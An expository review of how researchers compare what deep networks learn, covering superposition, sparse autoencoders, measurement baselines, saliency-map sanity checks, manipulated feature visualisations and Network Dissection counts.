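# Quantitative measures for comparing what deep networks have learned from images, audio and language

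## Networks, representations and what a ranking requires

A deep neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs fit a collection of examples. Researchers have trained such networks to label photographs, transcribe speech and continue text. Nobody specifies in advance what information in its input a network should use, and interpretability researchers try to find out afterwards. Most of their work describes one network at a time. A comparison must instead establish which of two networks has more of some property, such as features that people can recognise or information about the shapes of objects.

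In an invented example, a small image network sorts colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels into ten classes such as dog, car and ship. A photograph enters as 3,072 numbers, three colour values for each pixel, and passes through a stack of layers. The early layers are convolutional, which means that each slides a set of small filters over its input and records how well each filter matches the patch at each position. A filter together with its grid of results is called a channel. The last layer before the class scores has 64 neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer below, adds a constant and applies ReLU, which replaces negative results with zero.

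A unit is one such neuron or one such channel, and its activation is the number it outputs for a given input. If the sum in unit 17 is 2.3 for a photograph of a dog, its activation is 2.3, but if the sum is −0.8 for a photograph of a ship, its activation is 0. Running 1,000 photographs through the network and recording all 64 activations for each gives a table of 1,000 rows and 64 unnamed columns. This table is the layer's representation of those photographs.

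### Why a pixel is not a column

The missing names matter because names let a reader compare models. Suppose two analysts fit linear models of flu risk to the same patient records. A linear model multiplies each column by a coefficient and adds up the results, so if the coefficient on "vaccinated" is −0.4 in one model and −0.1 in the other, a reader can compare the two numbers because they concern the same thing. Lipton (2018), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, observes that this kind of reading requires individually interpretable inputs and is fragile even then, since the coefficient on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or immunodeficiency. A fair comparison therefore also requires both models to use the same set of columns, which the analysts can at least check.

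In unstructured input, the value at a given position has no fixed meaning to check. The pixel in row 10, column 14 shows a dog's ear in one photograph and sky in the next, and moving the camera slightly puts the ear at a different pixel. In a recording with 16,000 samples a second, trimming ten milliseconds of silence shifts every later value by 160 positions. In text, a token (a word or piece of a word) carries meaning, but its position does not, and two language networks often split the same sentence into different tokens.

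The hidden layers don't provide a fixed reference for comparing networks either. Swapping units 17 and 40 in the small network, along with the weights into and out of them, leaves every photograph's class scores unchanged, so unit 17 in one network has no natural partner in another. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes a stronger version of the problem for word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language networks assign to tokens. Applying a random linear transformation to an embedding and undoing it in the next set of weights changes every dimension but not what the network computes. An operation like ReLU breaks this symmetry and gives individual units a special status, but it does not guarantee that any of them will respond to something a person would recognise.

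Researchers have mostly responded by describing units in pictures and words. *Feature Visualization* (2017) details one method, which starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels step by step to raise a chosen unit's activation, producing a synthetic image. A simpler method searches a collection for the inputs that activate the unit most. A heat map shows how much each part of an input contributed to an output or activation, often by marking the pixels where a small change would alter the output most. Researchers also describe circuits, which are subsets of units and connections that suffice for some behaviour. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, traced one in InceptionV1, an image network from 2014, where a car-detecting unit responds to windows at the top of its field and wheels at the bottom. All of these descriptions are qualitative and don't provide a score.

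### Polysemantic units, superposition and sparse autoencoders

Scoring networks by counting the units that respond to something recognisable is ambiguous because some units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated properties. Olah and colleagues describe one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a unit in a small language network that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. It is unclear whether a count should treat that unit as four detectors, one or none.

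Many researchers have moved from studying units to studying features. A feature is a direction in a representation that responds to some property of the input. In the small network, a direction is a list of 64 numbers, one weight for each unit, and a single unit is the special case where all but one of the numbers are zero. A 64-unit layer has room for only 64 directions at right angles to one another, but for many more if the angles only need to be close to right angles.

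A representation uses superposition when it stores more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this by training tiny networks to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then recover them. The networks kept only the two most important features when the features were active most of the time, but stored extra ones along overlapping directions when they were rarely active.

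*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an even smaller example that shows why this works and why it complicates measurement. A single number stores two properties, say "has a wheel" and "has a whisker", with +1 for a wheel, −1 for a whisker and 0 for neither. A decoder that reads positive values as wheels and negative values as whiskers fails only when a photograph has both, because the two cancel. If each property occurs independently in 5% of photographs, both occur in one photograph in 400, and the decoder recovers about 95% of the variance in each property. The best linear decoder recovers exactly half, no matter how rare the properties are. So a probe (a small classifier trained on a frozen representation to predict a chosen property) can score badly on information that is present and easy to read by other means.

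Polysemantic units can occur without superposition, so they are not a reliable gauge of it, although the literature often treats the two as the same. Shi and colleagues take two features aligned with two units and rotate the pair by 45 degrees. Both units then respond to both features, although the features are still at right angles and no information has been lost. Bricken and colleagues found polysemantic units even in networks they had built to rule out superposition. They explain this with an example of one on-off unit and four mutually exclusive properties, each of which predicts a different next token. The average prediction error (cross-entropy) is about 0.82 if the unit fires for one property alone and about 0.69 if it fires for two, so training to reduce this error favours the polysemantic unit.

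The tool most researchers now use to get from units to features is the sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a representation as a few active features out of a large learned dictionary. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, it works like this:

1. Run a large body of input through the network and save the activations of one layer. Call one saved row *x*. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion rows from a layer of 512 units.
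2. Encode each row as a longer list of feature activations, *f* = ReLU(*E*(*x* − *b*) + *c*). Here *E* is a matrix of weights and *b* and *c* are constants, all of them learned. In the dictionary that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely, *f* has 4,096 entries.
3. Decode the list back into an approximation of the row, *x̂* = *b* + *Df*. Each column of the matrix *D* is the direction of one feature.
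4. Adjust *E*, *D*, *b* and *c* to reduce the squared difference between *x* and *x̂* plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the entries of *f*. The penalty pushes most entries to zero.

Infinitely many lists of 4,096 numbers would reproduce the same 512, and the penalty selects one by favoring lists with few active entries. Other versions drop the penalty and keep only the largest entries. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that sparse autoencoders also work on the early layers of an image network, where they split some polysemantic units into cleaner features and found curve detectors that examining single units had not revealed.

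The researcher chooses the size of the dictionary, which complicates ranking networks by their features. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on the same layer, so a raw count of features depends as much on the autoencoder as on the network. The features are also estimates, and common checks can give poor ones high scores. Shi and colleagues cite experiments in which autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several evaluations. Sparse autoencoder features are better candidates for a ranking to measure than units are, but researchers still have to show that the features belong to the network and are not products of the autoencoder.

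### What a ranking needs

To say that network A has more of a property than network B, a researcher needs to measure that property in both networks, on comparable things, and report it on a common scale with a known baseline. The error bar also needs to be smaller than the difference between the networks.

Measuring the same property is hard because loose phrases such as "the network represents texture" cover several claims. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim about a feature. A claim near the bottom is that some decoder can read the feature's value from the representation. A higher one is that altering the feature changes the network's behaviour through the expected pathway. The highest is that an account in terms of features predicts behaviour it was not fitted to. A probe result for A and an intervention result for B do not show how A and B compare, even if both appear under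 the heading "texture".

Ranking networks requires comparing at least layers with similar roles and features that matter to each network's output. A random sample might compare features that one network uses constantly with features that another hardly uses. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) addressed this problem by using the same 559 images for all six image networks it studied and selecting, for each image and network, the three features that contributed most to the prediction.

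A measure's baseline is the score it gives when there is nothing to find, and the same study shows that using the wrong baseline can reverse a ranking. In an earlier test, people saw images that strongly and weakly excited a unit, then picked which of two new images would also excite it, so guessing should give 50%. Colin and colleagues reran the test on two of the networks, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32, after replacing the strongly exciting images with moderately exciting ones that carried almost no information. People still scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, apparently because the weakly exciting images let them rule out the wrong answer. ResNet-50 led 83% to 80% in the original scores, but it was 23 points above its own baseline, while ViT-B/32 was about 26 points above its baseline (the study gives 27).

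A three-point gap is also weak evidence for a ranking. Suppose people correctly predict the behaviour of 80 out of 100 features in network A and 78 out of 100 in network B. The 95% interval on the difference is then roughly 11 points either way, and narrowing it to 2 points either way would take around 3,200 features per network. Asking more people about the same 100 features would not narrow it enough, because the uncertainty comes largely from which features were sampled. Colin and colleagues found in a pilot that testing more features did more to stabilise a network's score than repeating trials on each one. If the claim is about a design or a training method, testing one trained copy of each gives a sample size of one, however many features are tested.

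Task accuracy meets most of these requirements. The same test works for every image classifier, guessing among ten classes gives 10%, and large test sets keep the error bars small. But accuracy measures only whether the answers are right, not how the network reached them. In Lipton's example, the only orange objects in a set of photographs are basketballs. A network that labels everything orange a basketball will also score well on held-out photographs, because they share the coincidence. A network that relies on the ball's shape could get the same score.

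Accuracy also does not seem to be a proxy for how understandable a network's units are. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) compared nine networks whose accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, ranged from about 60% to 85%. Their interpretability scores fell in a much narrower range and, on photographs from the dataset, showed no dependence on accuracy. That study used the forced-choice test with the faulty baseline. Colin and colleagues used a different test and also found no correlation between interpretability and task performance. However, with only six networks, a rank correlation would have to be nearly perfect to be statistically significant, so their result rules out little more than a tight link.

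### Ranking networks and ranking explanation methods

Most quantitative comparisons in interpretability compare explanation methods rather than networks. *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* (2019) uses experiments with human participants to evaluate the quality of explanation methods, although its title suggests a ranking of networks. Such studies test different methods on the same network. Ranking networks requires applying one method to several networks, which is how the survey *Interpretable Deep Learning* (2021) defines the evaluation of model interpretability.

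The two questions can draw on the same scores, as in this table of invented numbers.

| | Network A | Network B | Average for the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method P | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Method Q | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Average for the network | 0.625 | 0.625 | |

Method P ranks ahead of method Q, but the ranking of the networks depends on the method. Network A is ahead with P, network B is ahead with Q, and the two tie on average. A paper that reported only the right-hand column would not show how the networks compare, and one that tested them with P alone would report A as the clear winner even though B is ahead with Q.

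Holding the method fixed is therefore necessary but not sufficient, and a careful comparison also repeats the ranking with a second method to see whether the order changes. Colin and colleagues did this for the part of their study in which people clicked where they expected a feature to respond. They scored the clicks against heat maps from one method, then against heat maps from an unrelated one, and the broad order of the six networks stayed the same. Whole measures agree less closely. *Cross-Model Consensus of Explanations and Beyond for Image Classification Models* (2021), which notes that the field has no agreed measure of interpretability, compared its ranking with one from Network Dissection, a method that matches units to labelled concepts. The two rankings were almost identical, except that Network Dissection put ResNet152 above DenseNet161, which was marginally ahead in the consensus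 scores.

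## Why descriptions of what a network has learned do not yield a ranking

Comparing pictures of what two networks' units respond to, or heat maps of the networks' decisions, is an unreliable way to judge which network has learned more sensible things. Some of the reasons concern the networks themselves, and others concern the tools and data used to make the pictures.

### Units have no counterparts in another network

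In the small image network, units 17 and 40 can trade places without changing any class score. This is one case of a more general symmetry. Write *f*(*x*) for the 64 activations of the last hidden layer on photograph *x*, and *g* for the step that turns them into class scores, so that the network's output is *g*(*f*(*x*)). Let *Q* be a matrix that rotates lists of 64 numbers. Its transpose *Q*ᵀ rotates them back, so applying *Q* and then *Q*ᵀ leaves every list as it was. Now build a second network whose layer outputs *Qf*(*x*), and replace *g* with *g′*(*r*) = *g*(*Q*ᵀ*r*). For every photograph,

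*g′*(*Qf*(*x*)) = *g*(*Q*ᵀ*Qf*(*x*)) = *g*(*f*(*x*)).

If two units have activations 3 and 1, and a class score is twice the first minus the second, the score is 5. Rotating the activations by 45 degrees gives about 1.41 and 2.83. Rotating the weights 2 and −1 the same way gives about 2.12 and 0.71, and the score is still 5. The original and rotated networks give the same score for every input, but their units can respond to quite different things.

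Shuffling the units is the special case in which *Q* only reorders the list. ReLU acts on every unit in the same way, so training could just as easily have produced the shuffled layer, and 64 units can be ordered in about 10⁸⁹ ways. Shuffling does not change the number of wheel detectors, because the layer still contains the same units, but other rotations change the units themselves. A layer that ends in ReLU cannot output most rotated versions of itself, because those contain negative numbers, but layers without ReLU do not have this restriction.

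The choice of axes matters more in some networks than in others. In image networks, rotating a layer reduces the number of units that match labelled concepts, so the original units have some special status there. The evidence from text is less favourable to units. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied the final layer of BERT, a language network that Google released in 2018. Two annotators read the ten sentences that most activated each of 25 units and the ten that scored highest along each of 33 random directions. Both annotators found a pattern shared by the sentences for 20 of the units (80%) and 27 of the random directions (82%). By this test, a gallery of BERT's units describes the network no better than a gallery of random directions.

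### Galleries show selected units

GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) has roughly seven thousand units. If only 1% of them responded to something striking, that would still be 70 units, more than enough to fill a figure. A figure showing a dozen such units would look equally good whether they made up 1% or 60% of the network. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) warns that visual inspection encourages cherry-picking, intentional or not, and can reinforce existing beliefs like a Rorschach test.

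Drawing units at random avoids cherry-picking, but a comparison then needs more units than a figure can show. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* estimated from a pilot, before running its forced-choice test, that detecting a ten-point gap between two networks would require at least 86 units from each.

Even a fair sample of units can mislead about the network, because a recognisable unit may matter little to the output, and its picture doesn't show whether it does. The best-known example is a "sentiment neuron" that researchers found in 2017 in a text-predicting network. Leavitt and Morcos cite a later experiment in which removing it barely affected the network's ability to detect sentiment. In their own earlier work on image classifiers, they added a training penalty that discouraged units from favouring particular classes. The networks performed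 about as well without such units, and sometimes better. However, in another language study they cite, removing units that were selective for linguistic features did more damage than removing less selective ones.

Even for a single unit, the input that excites it most may not resemble those that usually excite it. Leavitt and Morcos cite an example of a unit that responds to random visual noise, like television static. A method that searches for the optimal input may return a plain grey square. Grey is the average of all those noisy images and therefore the single most probable one, but in a space with thousands of dimensions almost no sample lies near the average.

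### Tools work better on some architectures than on others

Feature visualisation, which synthesises images that excite a unit, has many settings, and researchers mostly tuned them on GoogLeNet. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* applied the method to other networks and found that two settings mattered most, the number of steps and the weight on a term that makes the images in a batch differ. The best values depended on the network and on the unit's position in it, and sometimes differed between units in the same layer, so fixed values would have favoured some networks over others.

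The researchers therefore set both values separately for each unit:

1. Record the strongest activation that any photograph in the dataset produces in the unit.
2. Run at least 2,500 steps, and stop when the average size of the gradient is no longer falling.
3. Search for the largest diversity weight whose images still activate the unit at least as strongly as the best photograph.

This makes the images comparable in how well they activate their units, but it does not make the method equally suited to every network, because the researchers left its other design choices unchanged. They found no generally accepted version for vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. The one published adaptation produced intelligible images only when it added large-scale noise, which they thought turned the procedure into a random search. They left vision transformers out of that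 part of the study. A reader comparing published galleries could not tell whether a transformer's unclear images were due to its units or to the method.

Heat maps have a similar problem. Alber (2019), in *Software and application patterns for explanation methods*, ran various heat map algorithms on several image networks, using the same photograph of a baseball and the same code for each algorithm on every network. The quality of one algorithm's maps varied considerably between architectures, and some algorithms gave very sparse maps for the deeper networks. A sparse map could mean that the network relies on a small part of the image, or only that the algorithm behaves differently with more layers. The comparison used only one image, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

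The algorithms also have their own settings. Integrated Gradients, for example, adds up gradients along a straight path from a reference image to the photograph, then multiplies the total for each pixel by the difference between the two images at that pixel. Pixels that match the reference, such as black pixels when the reference is black, therefore score zero whatever the network does with them. Alber shows that the map changes substantially as the reference goes from black through grey to white, and notes that there is no clear criterion for choosing one. Picking the setting whose maps look most sensible risks confirmation bias, and in a comparison of networks it could favour the network used for tuning.

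### A picture can look right without depending on what the network learned

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether a heat map that highlights, for example, a bird reflects what the network has learned. They erased what a trained image network, Inception v3, had learned by replacing its weights with random numbers one block at a time, starting from the output. After each replacement, they made new heat maps and compared them with the originals.

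Maps based on the plain gradient changed as the network was randomised, as they should, and so did the coarser maps from GradCAM, which uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, which follows the gradient backwards but discards negative values at each ReLU, gave almost the same map however much of the network was random. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of the bird remained visible after several blocks had been randomised. Correlations with the original map stayed high when calculated without the sign of each pixel's score, but fell to zero almost as soon as randomisation began when the sign was included. A viewer comparing the maps by eye would have seen the bird in both and missed this change.

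In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. On new images, these networks did no better than chance. Guided Backpropagation nevertheless marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant, as one would expect if the network could recognise it. The maps least sensitive to these tests also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which involves no training.

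*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes how general these verdicts are, reporting that the outcome of the weight test depends on the images. When an image contained several objects and only one determined the label, both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation highlighted that object, and their maps looked different from those of a random network. The original result therefore does not justify discarding Guided Backpropagation altogether, but a method can still separate a trained network from a random one on some images and fail on others. Ranking two trained networks is harder, because they usually differ far less than a trained network and a random one.

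Feature visualisations can come apart from behaviour in a more dramatic way. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, altered networks so that their pictures changed while their treatment of photographs did not. One construction starts from a unit that detects feathers and another that detects doughnuts:

1. Train a small classifier to distinguish photographs from the synthetic images that arise during feature visualisation. This is easy, because those images start as noise and never look natural.
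2. Add a new unit that receives signals from both the feather unit and the doughnut unit.
3. Use the classifier's output to suppress one of the two signals. For a photograph the feather signal passes through, and for a synthetic image the doughnut signal does.

Geirhos and colleagues added a unit that responds to feathers in every photograph, but for which feature visualisation produces a picture of a doughnut. They repeated this for the whole last layer of InceptionV1 and could make the visualisations show any pattern they chose, including the Mona Lisa, while accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a different construction, they made the visualisations of all 512 units in one layer of ResNet-50 nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy. Two networks can therefore perform equally well even if the visualisations are varied in one and nearly identical in the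 other.

These constructions require someone who wants to deceive and can edit the network, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an ordinary InceptionV1. In each layer, they compared the activations produced by a class's visualisation with those produced by photographs of the class. They scaled similarity so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. Through roughly the first two thirds of the network, the visualisations scored around 0, meaning that a synthetic cat was no more like a photographed cat than a photographed pizza was. The similarity rose only in the later layers.

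They also proved a limit on what such pictures can guarantee. Suppose a viewer knows the inputs that give a unit its highest and lowest activations, and both values. The viewer can guess the midpoint for any new input and be wrong by at most half the range. For neural networks in general, no method of reading the pictures can guarantee a smaller error, because another network always exists with the same two extremes and very different behaviour in between. Visualisations may still be informative about many units in the networks people train, but a researcher would have to establish that separately for each network in a ranking.

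### What a unit seems to mean depends on the data

Real examples avoid the oddities of synthetic images, but which examples activate a unit most depends on the collection the researcher searches. Bolukbasi and colleagues show how much this matters with unit 221 in BERT's final layer. Among questions from the website Quora, its top sentences were about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, they were about events on particular dates. In a collection of novels, they were about characters taking out objects such as a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Each set alone would support a confident description of the unit, but the three descriptions would have little in common.

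Other units behaved like unit 221. Across four datasets, the annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per unit. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to how sentences are arranged in BERT's representation. Each dataset occupies its own region, so the sentences furthest along a given direction lie in a different place for each dataset. Sentences with similar meanings also lie close together, so the furthest few tend to share a topic whether or not the direction represents that topic.

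The choice of data also affected how interpretable the network appeared to be. Both annotators found a pattern for all 14 of the units they examined on the two Wikipedia datasets, but for only 6 of the 11 they examined on Quora questions and novels. The numbers are small, and they all come from one layer of one network. Even so, a researcher who described one copy of BERT using Wikipedia and an identical copy using novels could find a large gap in how interpretable they appeared. When comparing different networks, using the same data for both removes that error, but their ranking could still change with another dataset. Some directions probably have a stable meaning, since Bolukbasi and colleagues also found words that became steadily more or less frequent along a unit's direction. The researchers recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets to tell such directions from the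 rest.

### Sound and text are harder to inspect than photographs

Researchers developed most of these methods for photographs, which people can understand at a glance. Sound is usually displayed as a spectrogram, a picture that plots frequency against time and uses brightness to show the strength of each frequency. Few people can identify a spoken word from one. A single vowel appears as a stack of separate stripes, and when two people talk at once, their energy adds together in the same parts of the picture, whereas an object in a photograph usually hides what is behind it. A heat map that marks a patch of the spectrogram may therefore mark parts of several sounds without covering all of any one of them.

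Playing the marked patch as audio helps, but a typical spectrogram records only the strength of each frequency and leaves out its phase (the timing of the wave). Software has to estimate the phase, so what the listener hears is partly a product of that estimate. A person can look over nine photographs in a few seconds but needs a minute and a half to hear nine ten-second clips, which makes it more tempting to judge a network on a handful of units. Some speech networks take spectrograms of various resolutions and others take raw samples, so their heat maps do not share a grid.

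Feature visualisation is awkward to apply to text because it relies on small changes to the input, and no token lies a small step from "cat" in the direction of "dog". Researchers therefore depend heavily on real sentences, and readers are quick to find themes in them. In the BERT study, two annotators read 29 sets of ten sentences drawn at random. Both saw a pattern in 4 of the sets, and one of the two saw a pattern in another 11. Heat maps over text are also hard to compare when networks split words differently. If one network treats "unbelievable" as a single token and another splits it into three, the researcher has to decide whether to compare the first network's score with the sum, the average or the largest of the other three.

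### One network can have several correct explanations

Recent work suggests that networks often have no single correct explanation, so choosing tools and data carefully may not be enough. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough that the researchers could list every candidate explanation. One had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could do this in simpler logical steps by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or by checking in turn for each of the two input combinations that should output 1.

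Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits that gave the right output on their own. They found many that made no errors, and the units of a given circuit often had several valid interpretations. They then started from candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that implemented them. To test each match, they changed an intermediate value in the algorithm, made the matching change to the activations and checked whether the two outputs still agreed. Two different algorithms passed perfectly, each in several places. If both algorithms pass in network A and in network B, there is no basis for saying that A uses one and B uses the other, but a researcher who stopped at the first success in each network could easily publish that claim.

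These were toy networks, but a similar problem appears in small language networks that companies have released. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to the answer, Scar. For each question, he selected 12 units and overwrote their activations with those from a simpler question whose answer was the intermediate step, in this case Simba. This usually made the network prefer the intermediate answer, but overwriting 12 random units never did. He then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12.

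A few units were often enough to change the network's preferred answer, and in many cases two subsets with no unit in common each did so. Such pairs existed for 3 of 10 questions in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B, counting only the questions where the full group had worked. They were more common when the network was less confident in its original answer, although Yavuz chose the cut-off for that comparison after seeing some of the results. He also identified the pairs from the networks' scores for the two answers and did not check what text each subset would lead the network to produce.

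His results also show how a single example can reverse a comparison. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest sufficient subset had four units in Qwen and eight in Llama, which suggests that Qwen's mechanism is more compact. Across all the questions where the intervention worked, the median was four for Qwen and two for Llama, which suggests the opposite. Neither comparison is a sound basis for a ranking, since the two networks did not necessarily answer the same questions and the search covered only 12 units at a time.

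Results also depend on the kind of intervention. In an experiment on questions about capital cities, setting 12 units of a smaller Qwen network to zero cut its preference for the right answer by 27%. Replacing their values with those from other capital questions had almost no effect. The units carried a nearly constant signal that the network needed, and Yavuz found no evidence that they held information about the particular city.

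### Descriptions as a source of hypotheses

Researchers who visualise units can reasonably reply that they never meant the pictures as measurements. A picture may suggest that a network contains curve detectors, and other experiments can then test whether it does. Even critics accept this use. Geirhos and colleagues recommend feature visualisation for exploration but not for confirmation, and Leavitt and Morcos call intuition an indispensable first step.

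Leavitt and Morcos ask that the next step be a falsifiable hypothesis. As an example, they improve a weak claim, that units selective for particular features are the foundation of how networks function. No experiment could refute this claim, because "foundation" has no definite meaning. The prediction that such units exist is testable but not very informative, especially without a baseline for how many would arise by chance. A better prediction is that removing them will reduce accuracy. The strongest version is that removing units selective for curves will reduce accuracy on round objects in proportion to how selective the units are. This version also includes a rival hypothesis, that the network relies on directions spread across many units. If the rival is correct, removing those directions should do more damage than removing single units.

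To test whether network A relies on curve detectors more than network B does, a researcher could select units in both by the same rule, remove them, and compare how much accuracy each network loses on the same photographs of round objects. Removing the same number of random units from each network would provide a baseline. Pictures of what the units detect would help the researcher decide what to test, but the ranking would come entirely from the drops in accuracy.

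According to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), research based on interventions now comes closer to the standard Leavitt and Morcos set, and often states hypotheses that are weakly to moderately falsifiable. The paper adds that a claim precise enough to guide the repair of a network would need a stable unit of explanation, predictable effects from intervening on it and clear criteria for success. Yavuz's overlapping and interchangeable groups show how hard this stability is to achieve. If either of two separate sets of units can change an answer, a failed prediction about one set does not rule out such a mechanism in the network, and a successful one does not show that the researcher has found all of it.

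## Counting the units that match labelled concepts

A fixed rule can replace a viewer's judgment in deciding what each unit detects and whether the match is good enough to count. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) proposed such a rule for convolutional image networks. It treats each unit as a tool for outlining one kind of thing in photographs and compares the unit's outlines with labelled ones. A layer's score is the number of different things its units outline well enough to count.

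### From activations to a count

The labels come from Broden, a collection that Bau and colleagues assembled from five existing datasets. It covers 1,197 concepts, including objects, object parts, scenes, materials, textures and 11 colours. Most labels mark individual pixels, but textures and scenes apply to whole images. One pixel can carry several labels, so a pixel on a black cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

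The method scores a layer as follows:

1. Run every Broden image through the network and record each unit's activation at every position.
2. For each unit, find the value that only 0.5% of its activations exceed.
3. Enlarge the unit's grid of activations to the size of the image and mark the pixels that reach this value. The marked pixels are the unit's mask.
4. For each concept, count the pixels that are in both the mask and the label, and the pixels that are in at least one of them. Add up each count over the images and divide the first total by the second. The result is the intersection over union (IoU).
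5. Give the unit the concept with the highest IoU, and call the unit a detector if that IoU is above 0.04.
6. Count the different concepts that have at least one detector in the layer. Bau and colleagues call this the number of unique detectors.

Suppose a unit's mask covers 100 pixels, the label "dog" covers 200, and 60 pixels are in both. The union is 100 + 200 − 60 = 240 pixels, so the IoU is 60/240 = 0.25. If six units in the layer pass the cut-off for "dog" and one passes it for "wheel", the layer has two unique detectors.

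An IoU of 0.25 is high for this method, and the cut-off is only 0.04. If the mask again covers 100 pixels and the dogs cover 200, an overlap of 12 pixels is enough (12/288 is about 0.042), even though 88% of the mask lies outside the dogs. The cut-off is still well above chance for any single concept. A mask scattered at random over 0.5% of the pixels would have an IoU of about 0.003 with a concept that covers 1% of them. But each unit is compared with 1,197 concepts and assigned the best match, so some matches may be due to chance.

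Bau and colleagues checked the labels with human raters, who saw 15 image patches for each unit of AlexNet, an image network from 2012. The check included only units that people had been able to describe. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the method's labels and 91% of labels written by other people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. Broden has few words for the simple patterns that early layers respond to, so a low count in those layers may be due more to the missing words than to the units.

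### What the counts showed

Bau and colleagues compared networks at their last convolutional layer, where most object detectors appear. ResNet had the most unique detectors, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) extended the study and placed DenseNet between ResNet and VGG. Networks trained on Places, a collection of scene photographs, had more detectors than networks trained on ImageNet. The researchers suggest this is because a scene contains many objects, so detecting them is useful to the network.

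Other comparisons kept the AlexNet design almost unchanged and varied the training task. Some networks learned from labels that people had provided (supervised training), and others from tasks whose answers come from the data itself (self-supervised training), such as restoring the colours of a photograph or putting its shuffled pieces back in order. Supervised training on Places365, a version of Places with 365 scene classes, produced the largest number of unique detectors. The self-supervised networks had many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors. The network trained to restore colours, which saw only grey images, had almost no colour detectors. This is some evidence that the count depends on what a network has learned.

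The researchers also retrained AlexNet three times from different random starting weights. The resulting networks had similar numbers of detectors, so at least for this design, the count does not depend much on the starting weights. Removing dropout, which switches off random units during training, produced more texture detectors and fewer object detectors.

Adding batch normalisation, which rescales the activations in each layer during training, significantly reduced the count, although accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%. Bau and colleagues suspect that the rescaling makes it easier for training to rotate the layer's axes away from recognisable concepts. The effect doesn't predict how different architectures rank, since ResNet uses batch normalisation and still came first.

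Networks with more object detectors also tended to do better when researchers reused their last convolutional layer for new classification tasks. But the supervised and self-supervised networks formed two separate clusters, and supervision could have raised both the number of detectors and the accuracy on new tasks. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that more detectors make a supervised network more useful. On a task of recognising 40 human actions, a ResNet trained on ImageNet gave the best representation, although it had fewer object detectors than the same design trained on Places365.

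### Rotating a layer destroys most detectors

By the symmetry argument, a rotated layer can support exactly the same outputs as the original. Bau and colleagues therefore tested whether single units have any special status by applying a random rotation to the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer and counting the unique detectors again. The rotated layer had 80% fewer. Partial rotations reduced the number by less, and the loss grew with the angle.

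Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on Places365 and the other on ImageNet. The count dropped in both, and further in the Places365 network, which had started with more detectors. They also checked that a rotated layer is no harder to learn from. Starting from a network with 50.3% accuracy, they retrained the layers above the rotation point. Accuracy rose to 51.9% without a rotation and 51.7% with one.

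These results seem to conflict with the BERT study, where random directions looked as interpretable as single units. The networks and types of input differ, but so do the tests. The BERT annotators read only the top-scoring sentences. Zhou and colleagues found random combinations of units, including one for heads, whose top images looked highly consistent but whose IoU was lower than the best single unit's. Judging only the top-scoring examples can therefore miss a difference that appears when all the images are included.

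The count after rotation also provides a rough baseline. Arbitrary directions still yielded about a fifth as many detectors as the original units, so a raw count overstates how many detectors depend on the network's own units. A comparison could report each network's count before and after rotation.

### Is the count a fair scale?

Bau and colleagues describe IoU as comparable across networks, and its formula is the same for all of them. The number of unique detectors is harder to compare because it depends on the layer's width, the list of concepts and the mask threshold.

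A wider layer has more units that could match a concept. The last convolutional layer of ResNet-152 has 2,048 units, compared with 512 in VGG-16 and 256 in AlexNet. Bau and colleagues widened AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units and found many more unique detectors, although accuracy fell by about 0.5 percentage points. They also replaced the fully connected layers above it with averaging, so width was not the only change. A researcher who used the count to measure interpretability would rank the wider network higher.

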